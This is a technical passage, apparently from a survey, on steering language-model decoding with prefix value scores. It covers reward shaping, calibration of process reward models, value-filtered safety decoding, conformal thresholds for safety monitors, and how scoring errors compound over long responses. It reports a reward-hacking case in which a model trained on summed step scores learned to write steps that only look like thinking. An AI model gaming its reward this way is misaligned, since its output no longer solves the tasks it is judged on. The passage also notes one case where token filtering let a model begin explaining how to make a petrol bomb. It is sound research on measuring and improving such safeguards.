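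The alternative, CD-FUDGE, uses the final reward of one sampled completion as the target for every prefix in it. In the A/B example, CD-FUDGE trains the score of A toward 1 on about a fifth of samples and toward 0 on the rest, so it needs many samples to approximate the average of 0.2. CD-Q calculates that average directly, as 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0, once it has learned the two final scores. CD-Q can also learn from responses that the base model didn't write, because its target already includes the base model's probabilities. CD-FUDGE has to train on the base model's own completions, or it learns the average reward for whichever model or person wrote the data.

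CD-Q's weakness is that most of its targets are its own estimates. A network that gives 0.7 to every unfinished prefix has no error except where a prefix is one token from the end, since 0.7 is the average of 0.7s. The correction has to spread backwards from the final rewards. If the scores were entries in a table and the developer updated them all at once, news of the reward would take about 1,000 updates to reach the start of a 1,000-token response. (A neural network can be faster, because changing one score also changes the scores of similar prefixes.)

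Even if CD-Q were trained perfectly, Rohatgi and colleagues' theorem for graded rewards wouldn't apply to it. The scores would be self-consistent, but the decoder multiplies probabilities by exp(λ · score), and these multipliers would not be. With λ = 5, the multiplier for A is e^(5 · 0.2) = 2.7, while the multipliers for its endings average 30.5. This elevenfold rise is predictable, and B has no such rise, so controlled decoding opens with A too rarely.

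A trained network will satisfy the equation only roughly, so the size of the violation matters. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) call the one-step violation the Bellman error. They prove that, for a solution of T steps, a Bellman error of order 1/T is small enough for a method that keeps and resamples several drafts to run in polynomial rather than exponential time. Relative errors multiply across steps, but errors of this size keep the product bounded. For example, an error of 1 per cent at each of 100 steps compounds to a factor of at most 2.7. Zhu and Lu note that training a prefix's score toward the scores of its one-step continuations controls the Bellman error directly, whereas regression on final outcomes controls the overall error.

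### Adding up step rewards

Some systems turn prefix scores into a reward for each step and add the rewards along the path. The safe way to do this is to reward the change in score. Let Φ be any function of the prefix, and give each step the reward

Φ(prefix after the step) − Φ(prefix before it).

When these differences are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero for all finished responses, this total is the same for every response to the prompt. Adding it to r therefore leaves the ranking unchanged. It also leaves the target distribution unchanged, because a constant added to every reward cancels when dividing by Z. Adding such differences to the reward is called potential-based reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that it preserves the best policy. Rafailov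 and colleagues apply the result to language models, where the log-ratio of each token is the original reward plus a change in soft value.

The condition on finished responses matters because if Φ measures politeness and keeps its value at the end, the search maximises r plus the politeness of the finished message. The condition is unnecessary when Φ equals r on finished text and the system adds no other reward, since the total is then r minus a constant.

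Many decoders make the same choices whether they use the change in score or the score itself. When a decoder compares continuations of the same prefix, subtracting that prefix's score from each doesn't change which one scores higher. A beam search that adds up the changes also ranks prefixes as it would by their latest scores.

Adding up the raw scores is quite different. Suppose the prompt has a score of 0.5, and two solutions have these scores after each of three steps:

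| | Scores after each step | Sum of scores | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution that goes wrong at the end | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Solution that succeeds | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.5 |

The sum of scores favors the solution that fails, because it still counts the high scores from that solution's earlier steps. It also favors longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.5 total 5, while four steps at 0.9 total 3.6. Under the sum of changes, a step that leaves the score unchanged adds nothing, so padding a solution doesn't raise its total.

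*Stop Summation* (2025) reports this failure in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximize reward. Its process reward model gave high scores to steps that looked like thinking. Training on the sum of these scores taught the model to write only such steps, and it never solved the problem. The proposed fix is to credit each step with the lowest reward from that step onwards, so that the total doesn't grow with the number of steps. A search that ranks drafts by summed raw scores also favors long runs of steps that look good, even though the decoder doesn't learn from the rewards.

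## Calibration, and using a score as a safety threshold

An operator may want to act on the size of a score, for example by blocking a response once its chance of ending safely drops below 10 per cent. This only makes sense if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that one in ten prefixes scored 0.1 end safely when the base model finishes them, and likewise for every other score.

Two measures of calibration are common. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the response ends well and 0 otherwise. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a developer groups prefixes with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

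Suppose a developer tests three scorers on ten prefixes, split into two groups of five. Three prefixes in group 1 end well, and one in group 2 does.

| Scorer | Score for group 1 | Score for group 2 | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.15 |
| Corrected | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |

The overconfident scorer is 0.3 too high on half the prefixes, so its ECE is 0.15. Correcting it brings the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only falls to 0.20, because the endings are still uncertain. The constant scorer also has an ECE of zero, although it gives every prefix the overall success rate and so carries no information about which ones are better. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn about this weakness of ECE. (They are a different group from the Park and colleagues who studied masked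 decoding.)

### A calibrated scorer can be useless for steering

Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. The base model's responses end well 90 per cent of the time on easy prompts and 30 per cent of the time on hard ones. A scorer gives 0.9 to every prefix of a response to an easy prompt and 0.3 to every prefix of a response to a hard one. This scorer is calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.15, much better than the 0.24 for a constant score of 0.6. If it gives finished responses the same scores, it is also self-consistent.

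But siblings share a prompt, so this scorer rates them equally. Suppose the base model starts a hard problem with one of two steps, equally often, and one step leads to success 50 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A decoder that always chose the better step would succeed 50 per cent of the time. A decoder using this scorer succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the same as without steering. A developer can't detect this problem with a test that pools prefixes from many prompts, and has to compare siblings instead.

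### Which uses depend on the number

Ranking doesn't require calibration. If a scorer returns the square of every true success probability, its scores are badly wrong but their order is unchanged. Best-of-K, greedy decoding, blockwise selection and beam search therefore make the same choices as they would with the true probabilities, as Park and colleagues note for best-of-K and beam search.

Squaring does matter when the decoder uses the score's actual value. If two sibling prefixes succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, multiplying by the true values favors the better one by a factor of 2, while multiplying by the squares favors it by a factor of 4. A threshold of 0.3 would block a prefix with a 0.5 chance of success, because its squared score is 0.25.

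Stopping rules and sampling budgets also need the right number. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one correct solution (C = 0.99), the decoder needs 2 attempts when p = 0.9, 7 when p = 0.5 and 44 when p = 0.1. If a scorer gives 0.9 to a problem whose true success probability is 0.1, the decoder stops after two attempts and finds a correct solution 19 per cent of the time.

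### How far process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues measured success probabilities with rollouts. For each mathematics problem, a language model wrote eight solutions, then continued each solution eight times from every step. They did this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on MATH500 and 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

Their main process reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small open models of its kind. The table gives its ECE for four of the six models, before and after the repair.

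| Model that writes the solutions | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.07 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 97 per cent of the Brier score. One cause is that the scorer has no information about which model will finish the text, so it gives a weak model's prefix the same score as an identical prefix from a strong model. Another may be that its training labels partly reflect whether each step is correct, and a model can get the first step of a very hard problem right and still be unlikely to solve it.

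Standard recalibration methods apply one correction to all scores, for example by shrinking them toward 0.5. They did poorly on AIME, probably because a raw score of 0.9 means something different on a hard problem than on an easy one. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the process reward model on rollouts for 500 other problems, so the correction could depend on the text.

They trained it by quantile regression to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. For percentile β, prediction r and measured success rate p̃, the loss is

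β · max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p̃).

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The model therefore learns a cautious estimate, which the true success rate should exceed about nine times in ten. Caution makes sense when setting a budget of attempts, because an average estimate would give too few attempts to every problem that is harder than it looks.

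The repair clearly helps, but the 0.004 in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4 per cent of the AIME problems. A scorer that always returned a number near zero would do about as well.

Park and colleagues then used the 10th percentile to set the number of attempts, up to 64, with a target of C = 0.99. They still used the original scores to choose the winning attempt, since ranking doesn't need calibration. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

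| Model and test | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Budget from raw scores | Budget from calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (41) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (1.2) | 18.0% (62) |

With raw scores, the decoder nearly always stopped after one attempt and gained nothing. Calibrated scores kept most of the benefit of 64 attempts on MATH500 with much less compute. Oddly, accuracy on AIME fell by almost nine points even though the decoder made 62 of the 64 attempts. There were only 60 problems, so chance may explain much of the drop.

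Budgets also worked for beam search. One variant raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH500 from 70.2 to 85.4 per cent with 40 per cent of the usual computation. The smaller search may have helped because it had fewer chances to pick an overrated prefix.

### Scores with a margin of error

The success rates used for training are themselves uncertain. If a prefix has a true success probability of 0.5, the share of successes in 16 rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.125, so labels of 0.4 and 0.6 are both unremarkable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore train a scorer to predict two numbers, a success probability μ and a concentration κ. Together these define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, with standard deviation

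√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

For μ = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.20 if κ = 4 and 0.06 if κ = 50. Training maximizes the probability the model assigns to the observed number of successes, so it penalizes a wrong prediction more when κ is high.

Li and colleagues tested the scorer on four sets of mathematics problems with images. When they used it to choose among 16 finished solutions, marking down those with many uncertain steps, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard process reward model. They also used it to stop sampling once the leading solution's pessimistic score exceeded every rival's optimistic score. Until then, the decoder returned to a doubtful step in a strong rival and tried new continuations. This used 17 to 34 per cent fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly in all eight comparisons. A version with a standard scorer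 and no reliability estimate used even fewer tokens but was less accurate, scoring 21.4 per cent on one test, compared with 26.0 per cent for the full method.

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, learn the whole distribution of possible success probabilities. They point out that a model trained to predict a few percentiles separately may put the 10th above the 50th. They avoid this with optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another. When the distributions are over single numbers, the map is always increasing, so the percentiles stay in order.

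A distribution over a problem's possible success probabilities gives a better estimate of how many attempts to allow than their average does. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, which suggests that 7 attempts are enough for a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the probability is 0.1, 7 attempts succeed only 52 per cent of the time, so the overall chance is 76 per cent. Averaging the chance of success over both possibilities shows that reaching 99 per cent takes 38 attempts.

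Ma and colleagues' method reduced ECE on AIME by an average of 52 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for quantile regression. However, their quantile regression was simpler than Park and colleagues' and didn't fine-tune the scorer. The two papers' results also aren't directly comparable, because they report different uncorrected ECEs for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME with the same process reward model. Park and colleagues report 0.51, while Ma and colleagues report 0.77, which was still 0.42 after their correction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce meaningful estimates if the original scorer ranks prefixes badly.

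A scorer can also be right about the wrong model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score in two:

score − success probability of the steered model = (score − success probability of the rollout model) + (success probability of the rollout model − success probability of the steered model).

Suppose a prefix scores 0.8. From that prefix, the strong model that produced the training rollouts succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but the steered model succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. The score is then 0.4 too high, with 0.1 of the error due to poor training and 0.3 due to the change of model. In the reported tests, errors centred on zero when the rollout model finished familiar kinds of problem. When a much weaker model finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially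 on unfamiliar problems.

Their remedy is to train several scorers, give more weight to those that best explain held-out rollouts, and then shift weight toward the lower scores. For example, two equally trusted scores of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6, and a typical shift might lower that to 0.45. They report more accurate scores and better results on problems with images. But the size of the shift depends on how much the scorers disagree, not on which model will finish the text. If all the scorers return 0.8, the combined score stays at 0.8, however weak the steered model is.

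### Filtering tokens by their chance of a safe ending

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the success probability as a safety threshold. With V(prefix) as the probability that the base model finishes the prefix safely, the decoder keeps only tokens for which V is at least c and rescales their probabilities:

π_c(token) ∝ π_ref(token) if V(prefix + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

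Of all next-token distributions that avoid tokens below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and values of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.05. With c = 0.1, the filter removes only the third token, and the other two then have probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22. The chance of a safe ending rises from 0.79 to 0.87, even if the decoder never filters again.

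Filtering with exact values can't lower the chance of a safe response, for the same reason as other steering with exact average values. A prefix's value is the mean of its extensions' values, and the filter removes only the lowest of them, so the mean of the rest can't be lower. Repeating this step backwards from the finished response to the prompt proves the claim.

The proof also implies that the chance of a safe ending is at least c from any point in the response. Every prefix the decoder reaches has a value of at least c under the base model, and continued filtering can only raise it.

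An exact filter with any floor c above zero would make every response safe, provided it finds an allowed first token. This holds even at c = 0.1, where the floor alone guarantees only a one in ten chance of safety. The exact value of a finished response is 0 or 1, so the filter would reject any token that completes an unsafe response. It also wouldn't run out of allowed tokens, because a prefix with a value of at least c must have at least one extension with a value of at least c.

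With exact values, the threshold mainly determines how early the filter intervenes. A very low threshold lets the model write until almost no safe ending is possible, then forces an ending it would rarely have produced, much as masking did with the binary strings. A higher threshold acts sooner but changes more responses that would have ended safely anyway. In general, no threshold makes the filter reproduce the base model's distribution of safe responses, because the filter treats a token with a value of 0.15 just like one with 0.95 if both pass.

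### How many safe responses the filter disturbs

Einbinder and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary if the base model's response would have been safe without it. If a prompt's responses are safe with probability p, they prove that the share of safe responses that ever fall below the threshold is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

The paper's proof uses the martingale property of exact values, but simple counting gives the same result. Take 1,000 responses to a prompt with p = 0.9, of which 100 are unsafe, and halt each one as soon as its value falls below c = 0.1. Fewer than one in ten of the halted responses would have ended safely, so the filter halts more than nine unsafe responses for every safe one. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, it halts at most 11 of the 900 safe ones, or 1.2 per cent. With p = 0.5, it halts at most 55 of 500, or 11 per cent. The same count works for a mixture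 of prompts if p is the overall share of safe responses.

The count relies on fewer than one in ten halted responses being safe, and a learned score doesn't ensure that. Even a score calibrated over all prefixes may not, because the filter acts the first time the score drops below the threshold, and some drops are only noise. Suppose a safe response has a true value of 0.95 throughout, but at each token the estimate has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of falling below 0.1. Over 500 tokens, the filter would halt this response 39 per cent of the time.

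### Setting the threshold from held-out responses

Einbinder and colleagues restore the bound with conformal risk control, which sets a threshold from examples without assuming that the scores are accurate. They take n safe responses that the base model wrote to held-out prompts, and record the lowest estimated value in each. A filter with threshold c would have interfered with a response exactly when this minimum is below c. For a target rate α, they choose the highest c that would have disturbed at most

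⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1

of the n responses, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 860 safe responses and α = 0.05, that is 42. The filter then disturbs a new safe response with probability at most α, averaged over the possible held-out sets.

The guarantee holds for any scorer, including a badly calibrated one, because it depends only on the order of the minima. Squaring every score would square the threshold and leave every decision the same. A poor scorer forces a lower threshold, so the filter catches less unsafe text. The guarantee also requires new safe responses to come from the same source as the held-out ones, which may not be true if the users change or a new kind of attack appears.

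A safety guard that stops a response can set its threshold in the same way. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of guarantee. Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate below α on average, so an unlucky held-out set can still produce a threshold with too many false alarms. The stricter alternative keeps the rate below α for all but a small, chosen fraction of held-out sets, but its threshold is more conservative. Developers face the same choice when they cut a model's reasoning short to save computation. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) recommends the stopping rule that uses the least computation among those that pass such a test.

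Schirmer and colleagues found that both kinds of threshold kept false alarms within the limit, but the share of bad responses caught depended on the scorer. That share was close to 100 per cent with a scorer trained to detect harm token by token, and below 80 per cent on another dataset with a general-purpose safety classifier. For mathematics, they also tried replacing a process reward model with the language model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent, this reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90 per cent to about 50 per cent.

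A developer can instead limit the harm that gets through. *CORA* (2026) does this for an AI agent that operates a phone. Each proposed action gets a risk score, and the agent carries out only those that score below a threshold. The method sets the threshold so that, on average, the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out is at most α. The share of executed actions that are harmful can exceed α. If the agent carries out 10 of 100 proposed actions and one of those 10 is harmful, it meets a limit of α = 1 per cent, although 10 per cent of the actions it carried out were harmful.

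That approach works because a blocked action does no harm. But a filter that replaces a token lets the response continue, and the new text may be unsafe. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, the base model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but began to explain after the filter changed a word. The held-out responses contain no such replacements, so they can't be used to limit this kind of harm.

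### Filtering compared with exponential reweighting

Einbinder and colleagues compare how much errors in V can change the next-token probabilities under filtering and under controlled decoding's exponential reweighting by exp(λ · V). If no estimate is off by more than η, the total variation distance between the correct and the actual probabilities under exponential reweighting is at most

tanh(λη/2).

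For λ = 10 and errors of up to 0.1, this is 0.46.

For filtering, an error matters only if it moves a token's score across the threshold. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, the threshold c is 0.3, and errors are again at most 0.1. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.5, no such error changes the filter's output. If they are 0.9 and 0.25, a filter using the true values removes the second token, but one that estimates its value as 0.33 keeps it, and the model then samples it with probability 0.5. Filtering is therefore the more robust method when few tokens have values near the threshold, but can be the less robust one when many do.

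To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores. The filter produced a higher share of safe responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the filter was already ahead on all three datasets without noise. On one dataset, the most noise lowered the filter's share from 93.5 to 87.5 per cent and left controlled decoding at 79.5. The researchers also ran controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting they tried. At that setting, the scores change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so noise in the scores has little effect.

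### Results with a learned filter

The main experiments used Mistral-7B and three prompt sets, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many harmful prompts. The scorer was a small network that took Mistral's internal activations as input. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts, each with 16 or 24 responses labelled safe or unsafe by Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same Llama model to evaluate the final results, so any consistent mistakes in its labels also affect the reported gains. Its labels matched human judgements on 91 per cent of 280 examples.

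At each step, the decoder drew one token and kept it if its score passed the threshold. Otherwise it drew up to 39 more and took the first that passed, or the highest-scoring one if none did. Because it could keep a token that failed the threshold, even a perfect scorer would not guarantee the safety floor. The table shows the results for different limits on unnecessary interventions. Without steering, 84 per cent of responses were safe on HH-RLHF and 86 per cent on BeaverTails.

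| Limit α | HH-RLHF: safe | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 83% | 86.5% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 64% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 44% | 90.0% | 48% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 31% | 92.5% | 31% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 13% | 95.0% | 15% |

The rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to α, as intended. But a limit of 5 per cent brought no measurable gain in safety, and reaching 90 per cent safe responses on both datasets required letting the filter intervene in up to 45 per cent of responses that were safe without it.

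The baselines were ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, which accepts or rejects tokens against a target that rises as the response gets longer. All three used the same scorer and changed every response. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses stayed much closer to the base model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to theirs or somewhat better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. Helpfulness fell as filtering became stricter, from 50 to 42 per cent on HH-RLHF. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful.

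The scorer ranked responses well but was poorly calibrated. It scored a randomly chosen safe response above an unsafe one about 95 per cent of the time, but its ECE was between 0.13 and 0.20. Conformal risk control compensates for the poor calibration when setting the threshold, but it can't help the decoder choose between siblings. The ranking was about as good in the first quarter of a response as in the last, so the scorer may mostly have recognized dangerous prompts, like the scorer that gives 0.9 to easy prompts and 0.3 to hard ones. That would help explain why the filter had to intervene so often before safety improved.

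## How small scoring errors grow with length

A decoder that reweights every token relies on its scorer at every step, possibly thousands of times in a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues show with an example that this can do serious damage even when the scorer is nearly perfect.

### A 10 per cent error in a three-letter alphabet

The base model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and the outcome evaluator passes any response that contains no c. The target distribution is therefore uniform over strings of H letters made up of a's and b's. A prefix of h letters has a success probability of (2/3)^(H−h) if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise.

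The scorer gives these exact values, except that its score for every prefix ending in *a* is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The weights of *a*, *b* and *c* are then in the ratio (1 + ε) : 1 : 0, so the decoder picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1, this probability is about 0.524 instead of the correct 0.5.

The average surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, but the standard deviation of the number of a's grows only with √H, so the surplus eventually exceeds it.

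| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, steered | Standard deviation | Total variation distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

At 400 letters the surplus is about one standard deviation, and many steered responses could be mistaken for samples from the target. At 10,000 letters it is nearly five standard deviations, and counting the a's would distinguish steered responses from target samples almost every time. In general, the surplus for a response of H letters is ε√H/(2 + ε) standard deviations, so keeping it the same in a response 100 times as long requires a scorer about ten times as accurate.

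Every one of these responses still obeys the rule, because the scorer gives zero to any prefix with a c. The pass rate is therefore 100 per cent at every length, so it doesn't show that the distribution has drifted. At 10,000 letters, a response with equal numbers of a's and b's is about 85,000 times rarer than it should be. That doesn't matter to someone who needs a single valid string, but it does to a developer who wants varied test inputs for a program.

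The scorer never overrates anything by more than 10 per cent, yet the decoder makes a string of 400 a's about 120 million times too likely. The decoder compares siblings afresh at each step, so the same 10 per cent error enters 400 times. (Self-consistent scorers escape this, because their errors at successive prefixes have to agree.)

### A score that is right but one token late

In the other example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the right information reaches the scorer too late. The base model writes H random binary digits, the outcome score r is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. The target distribution weights each response by e raised to the number of 1s, so each digit is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73.

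The scorer gives each prefix the exact score for the prefix one digit shorter. For example, it gives "0110" the correct score for "011". Both candidates for the next digit follow the same digits, so they get the same score. Rescaling cancels that score, so the decoder writes exactly what the base model would have written.

This time the decoder loses reward, with an average outcome score of 0.5 against 0.73 for the target distribution. The combined objective J, which subtracts the KL penalty, is 0.62 for the target and 0.5 for the decoder, so steering has gained nothing. The scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, however long the response.

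Real scorers can be late in this way when quality is hard to judge at some points and obvious soon afterwards, as with a line of code whose bug shows only on the next line. Rohatgi and colleagues built such a task. The correct score at many positions depended on whether a count was odd or even, which is known to be hard for neural networks to learn, but later positions in the text revealed the answer. A decoder that could delete tokens found passing responses faster than plain reweighting did, and its advantage grew with length.

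### How accurate each score must be

Suppose every score is within a factor κ of the correct one. The general limit from Rohatgi and colleagues, H · √(2 log κ), makes tokenwise reweighting look worse than it is. At each step, the decoder's probabilities are the correct ones multiplied by errors between 1/κ and κ, then rescaled. By a standard inequality, such a change adds at most (log κ)²/2 to the KL divergence from the target. Over H tokens that comes to at most H(log κ)²/2, and the total variation distance is therefore at most

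(log κ)/2 · √H.

With errors of up to 1 per cent and 1,000 tokens, this limit is 0.16, while the older one is a meaningless 141. The loss on J is at most β · H(log κ)²/2, or about 0.01 for β = 0.2. The three-letter example shows that the factor of √H can't be removed, so for plain reweighting the errors must shrink roughly as 1/√H.

Zhu and Lu's requirement is stricter because they measure the Bellman error ε, the one-step violation of self-consistency. They prove that the total variation distance after T steps is at most 2Tε, a bound that is informative only if ε is below 1/(2T). Bellman errors compound, so an error of 1 per cent at each of 100 steps can make the score of an opening A 2.7 times its correct value. A decoder choosing between A and an equally good, correctly scored opening B would then pick A 73 per cent of the time.

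With a Bellman error of 10 per cent, the same process could inflate A's score by a factor of nearly 14,000, and no decoder can make much use of scores that inaccurate. Zhu and Lu prove that in the worst case, any method that samples reasonably close to the target needs time that grows like (1 + ε)^(2T/3), which is exponential in T for any fixed ε. In the three-letter example, by contrast, no score is off by more than 10 per cent at any length, and a better decoder can correct the error.

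### Two error bounds that are enough

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a better decoder that can delete tokens as well as add them. They prove that it works under either of two conditions on the scorer, with a different guarantee for each. Neither condition is enough to make plain reweighting work.

Suppose the score of every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct one, and the scores of finished responses are exact. The decoder can then get as close to the target distribution as the operator likes, in time that grows polynomially with length. ε can be large and doesn't have to shrink as the text gets longer. Even the delayed scorer meets this condition, with ε = 1, once it has the exact scores for finished responses. The multiplicative bound is enough because no branch of possible text is over- or underweighted by more than this factor, however many tokens lead to it. *VGB for Masked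 Diffusion Model* (2026) relies on the same condition for models that fill in the tokens of a response in any order.

**An average multiplicative bound over the target's prefixes.** A learned scorer will probably be badly wrong somewhere, so a bound at every prefix is a lot to ask. The weaker condition is that, for prefixes of each length drawn from the target distribution,

average of (score / correct score) ≤ 1 + ε and average of (correct score / score) ≤ 1 + ε.

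One of these limits overrating and the other underrating. The guarantee is also weaker. Except for a set of responses that holds a fraction δ of the target's probability, no response becomes rarer than it should be by more than a factor of 48H(1 + ε)²/δ. For H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 58,000. This is large, but it grows only in proportion to length, whereas plain reweighting in the three-letter example makes typical responses exponentially rarer. Because of this bound, an operator who wants a passing response can find one by sampling repeatedly and checking the results.

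Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, find that a very similar condition is enough for methods that keep and resample several drafts. Their measure of error equals the product of the two averages above, minus 1, if the scorer gives zero to hopeless prefixes. Multiplying all scores at a given length by the same number leaves this product unchanged, as it should, since only relative scores affect which drafts survive. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) also averages over target distributions in a version for continuous outputs, where scoring errors slow the method down but don't change the distribution it eventually reaches.

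Golowich and colleagues tested whether the measure matters in practice by steering a language model's responses to one prompt toward the distribution it would have produced for another. The correct scores are easy to compute in this case, and the scorer's error predicted well how far the output was from the target. On mathematics problems, the estimated error did not predict accuracy, and scorers with a larger estimated error often did better. One possible reason, illustrated by the three-letter example, is that a decoder can be far from the target distribution and still pass every time.

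### Three error bounds that are not enough

Rohatgi and colleagues also construct counterexamples to three conditions that look more natural. In each, the scorer appears excellent by the stated measure, but a decoder using it has no practical way to find the responses that hold a large part of the target's probability.

**An average multiplicative bound over the base model's prefixes.** Suppose the base model writes 40 random binary digits, and the target gives weight only to responses that begin with twenty zeros. After the zeros, one secret ending has a weight of about 1, and each of the other million or so endings has a weight of about one in a million. The other endings' weights add up to about 1, so the secret ending gets half of the target's probability. The scorer is exact for the first twenty digits, then treats the secret ending like the others.

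The base model writes twenty zeros about once in a million attempts, so the mistake changes the average ratio by only about a millionth. The ratio of correct score to actual score averages about half a million over the target's own responses. A decoder that reaches the twenty zeros has to guess the secret ending.

**An additive bound.** Now suppose that only one of the 40-digit responses is correct. Even after twenty correct digits, the base model has a one in a million chance of finishing correctly. A scorer that gives zero to every prefix of up to twenty digits is therefore never wrong by more than a millionth on those prefixes, but it can't guide the decoder through the first half of the response. The decoder needs the ratio between the scores of sibling prefixes, and when success is rare, a tiny absolute error can destroy that ratio.

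An additive error bound works if it is proportional to the base model's success rate on the prompt. Suppose the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time and every score is within 0.001 of the true value, which is a tenth of the success rate. Adding 0.001 to every score ensures that no prefix is underrated, and the adjusted scores meet the average condition over target prefixes with ε = 0.2. The operator has to know the success rate to set this bound, and for a hard prompt the allowed error is very small.

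A bound on the mean squared error of the soft value does not guarantee valid steering, even if the error is small on both the base model's prefixes and the target's. For example, suppose each response is 100 digits long. The base model starts with 0 only once in 100 million attempts and otherwise writes at random. The target starts with 0 half the time, and after that 0 it almost always follows a hidden sequence of 99 digits. The scorer is exact after a 1, but after a 0 it gives every prefix the score that is correct only for the hidden sequence.

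The base model hardly ever writes the 0, and the target hardly ever leaves the hidden sequence, so the scorer's mistakes add little to its average error under either one. The mean squared error is at most one in a million, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the very small β in this construction, that is a typical error of about 4β, and it shrinks relative to β as responses get longer. But the mistakes are all on steps that leave the hidden sequence, which a decoder has to recognise and reject.

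The average multiplicative condition does detect rare wrong digits. Each wrong digit lowers the correct multiplier by a factor of about 100 million, so even very rare ones greatly increase the average ratio of the score to the correct score, which roughly doubles with every digit.

### Why ordinary training gives the wrong kind of accuracy

The usual training method fits prefix scores to the final outcomes of base-model samples by least squares. This controls an additive error averaged over the base model's prefixes, so it combines two of the measures that fail.

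The underlying trouble is that a steered decoder visits different text from the text in the training data. The target distribution makes a prefix more likely by a factor of

(correct score of the prefix) / (correct score of the prompt).

In the three-letter task this factor is 1.5 for every letter. After 20 letters, only 3 in 10,000 of the base model's prefixes contain no c, while all of the target's are free of it. A developer who collects 10,000 training responses gets about three examples of the kind of prefix the steered decoder will score, and by 40 letters probably none. If responses are 40 letters long, a network that scored every 20-letter prefix as zero would have a mean squared error of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Better steering makes this mismatch worse because it moves the text further from what the base model usually writes.

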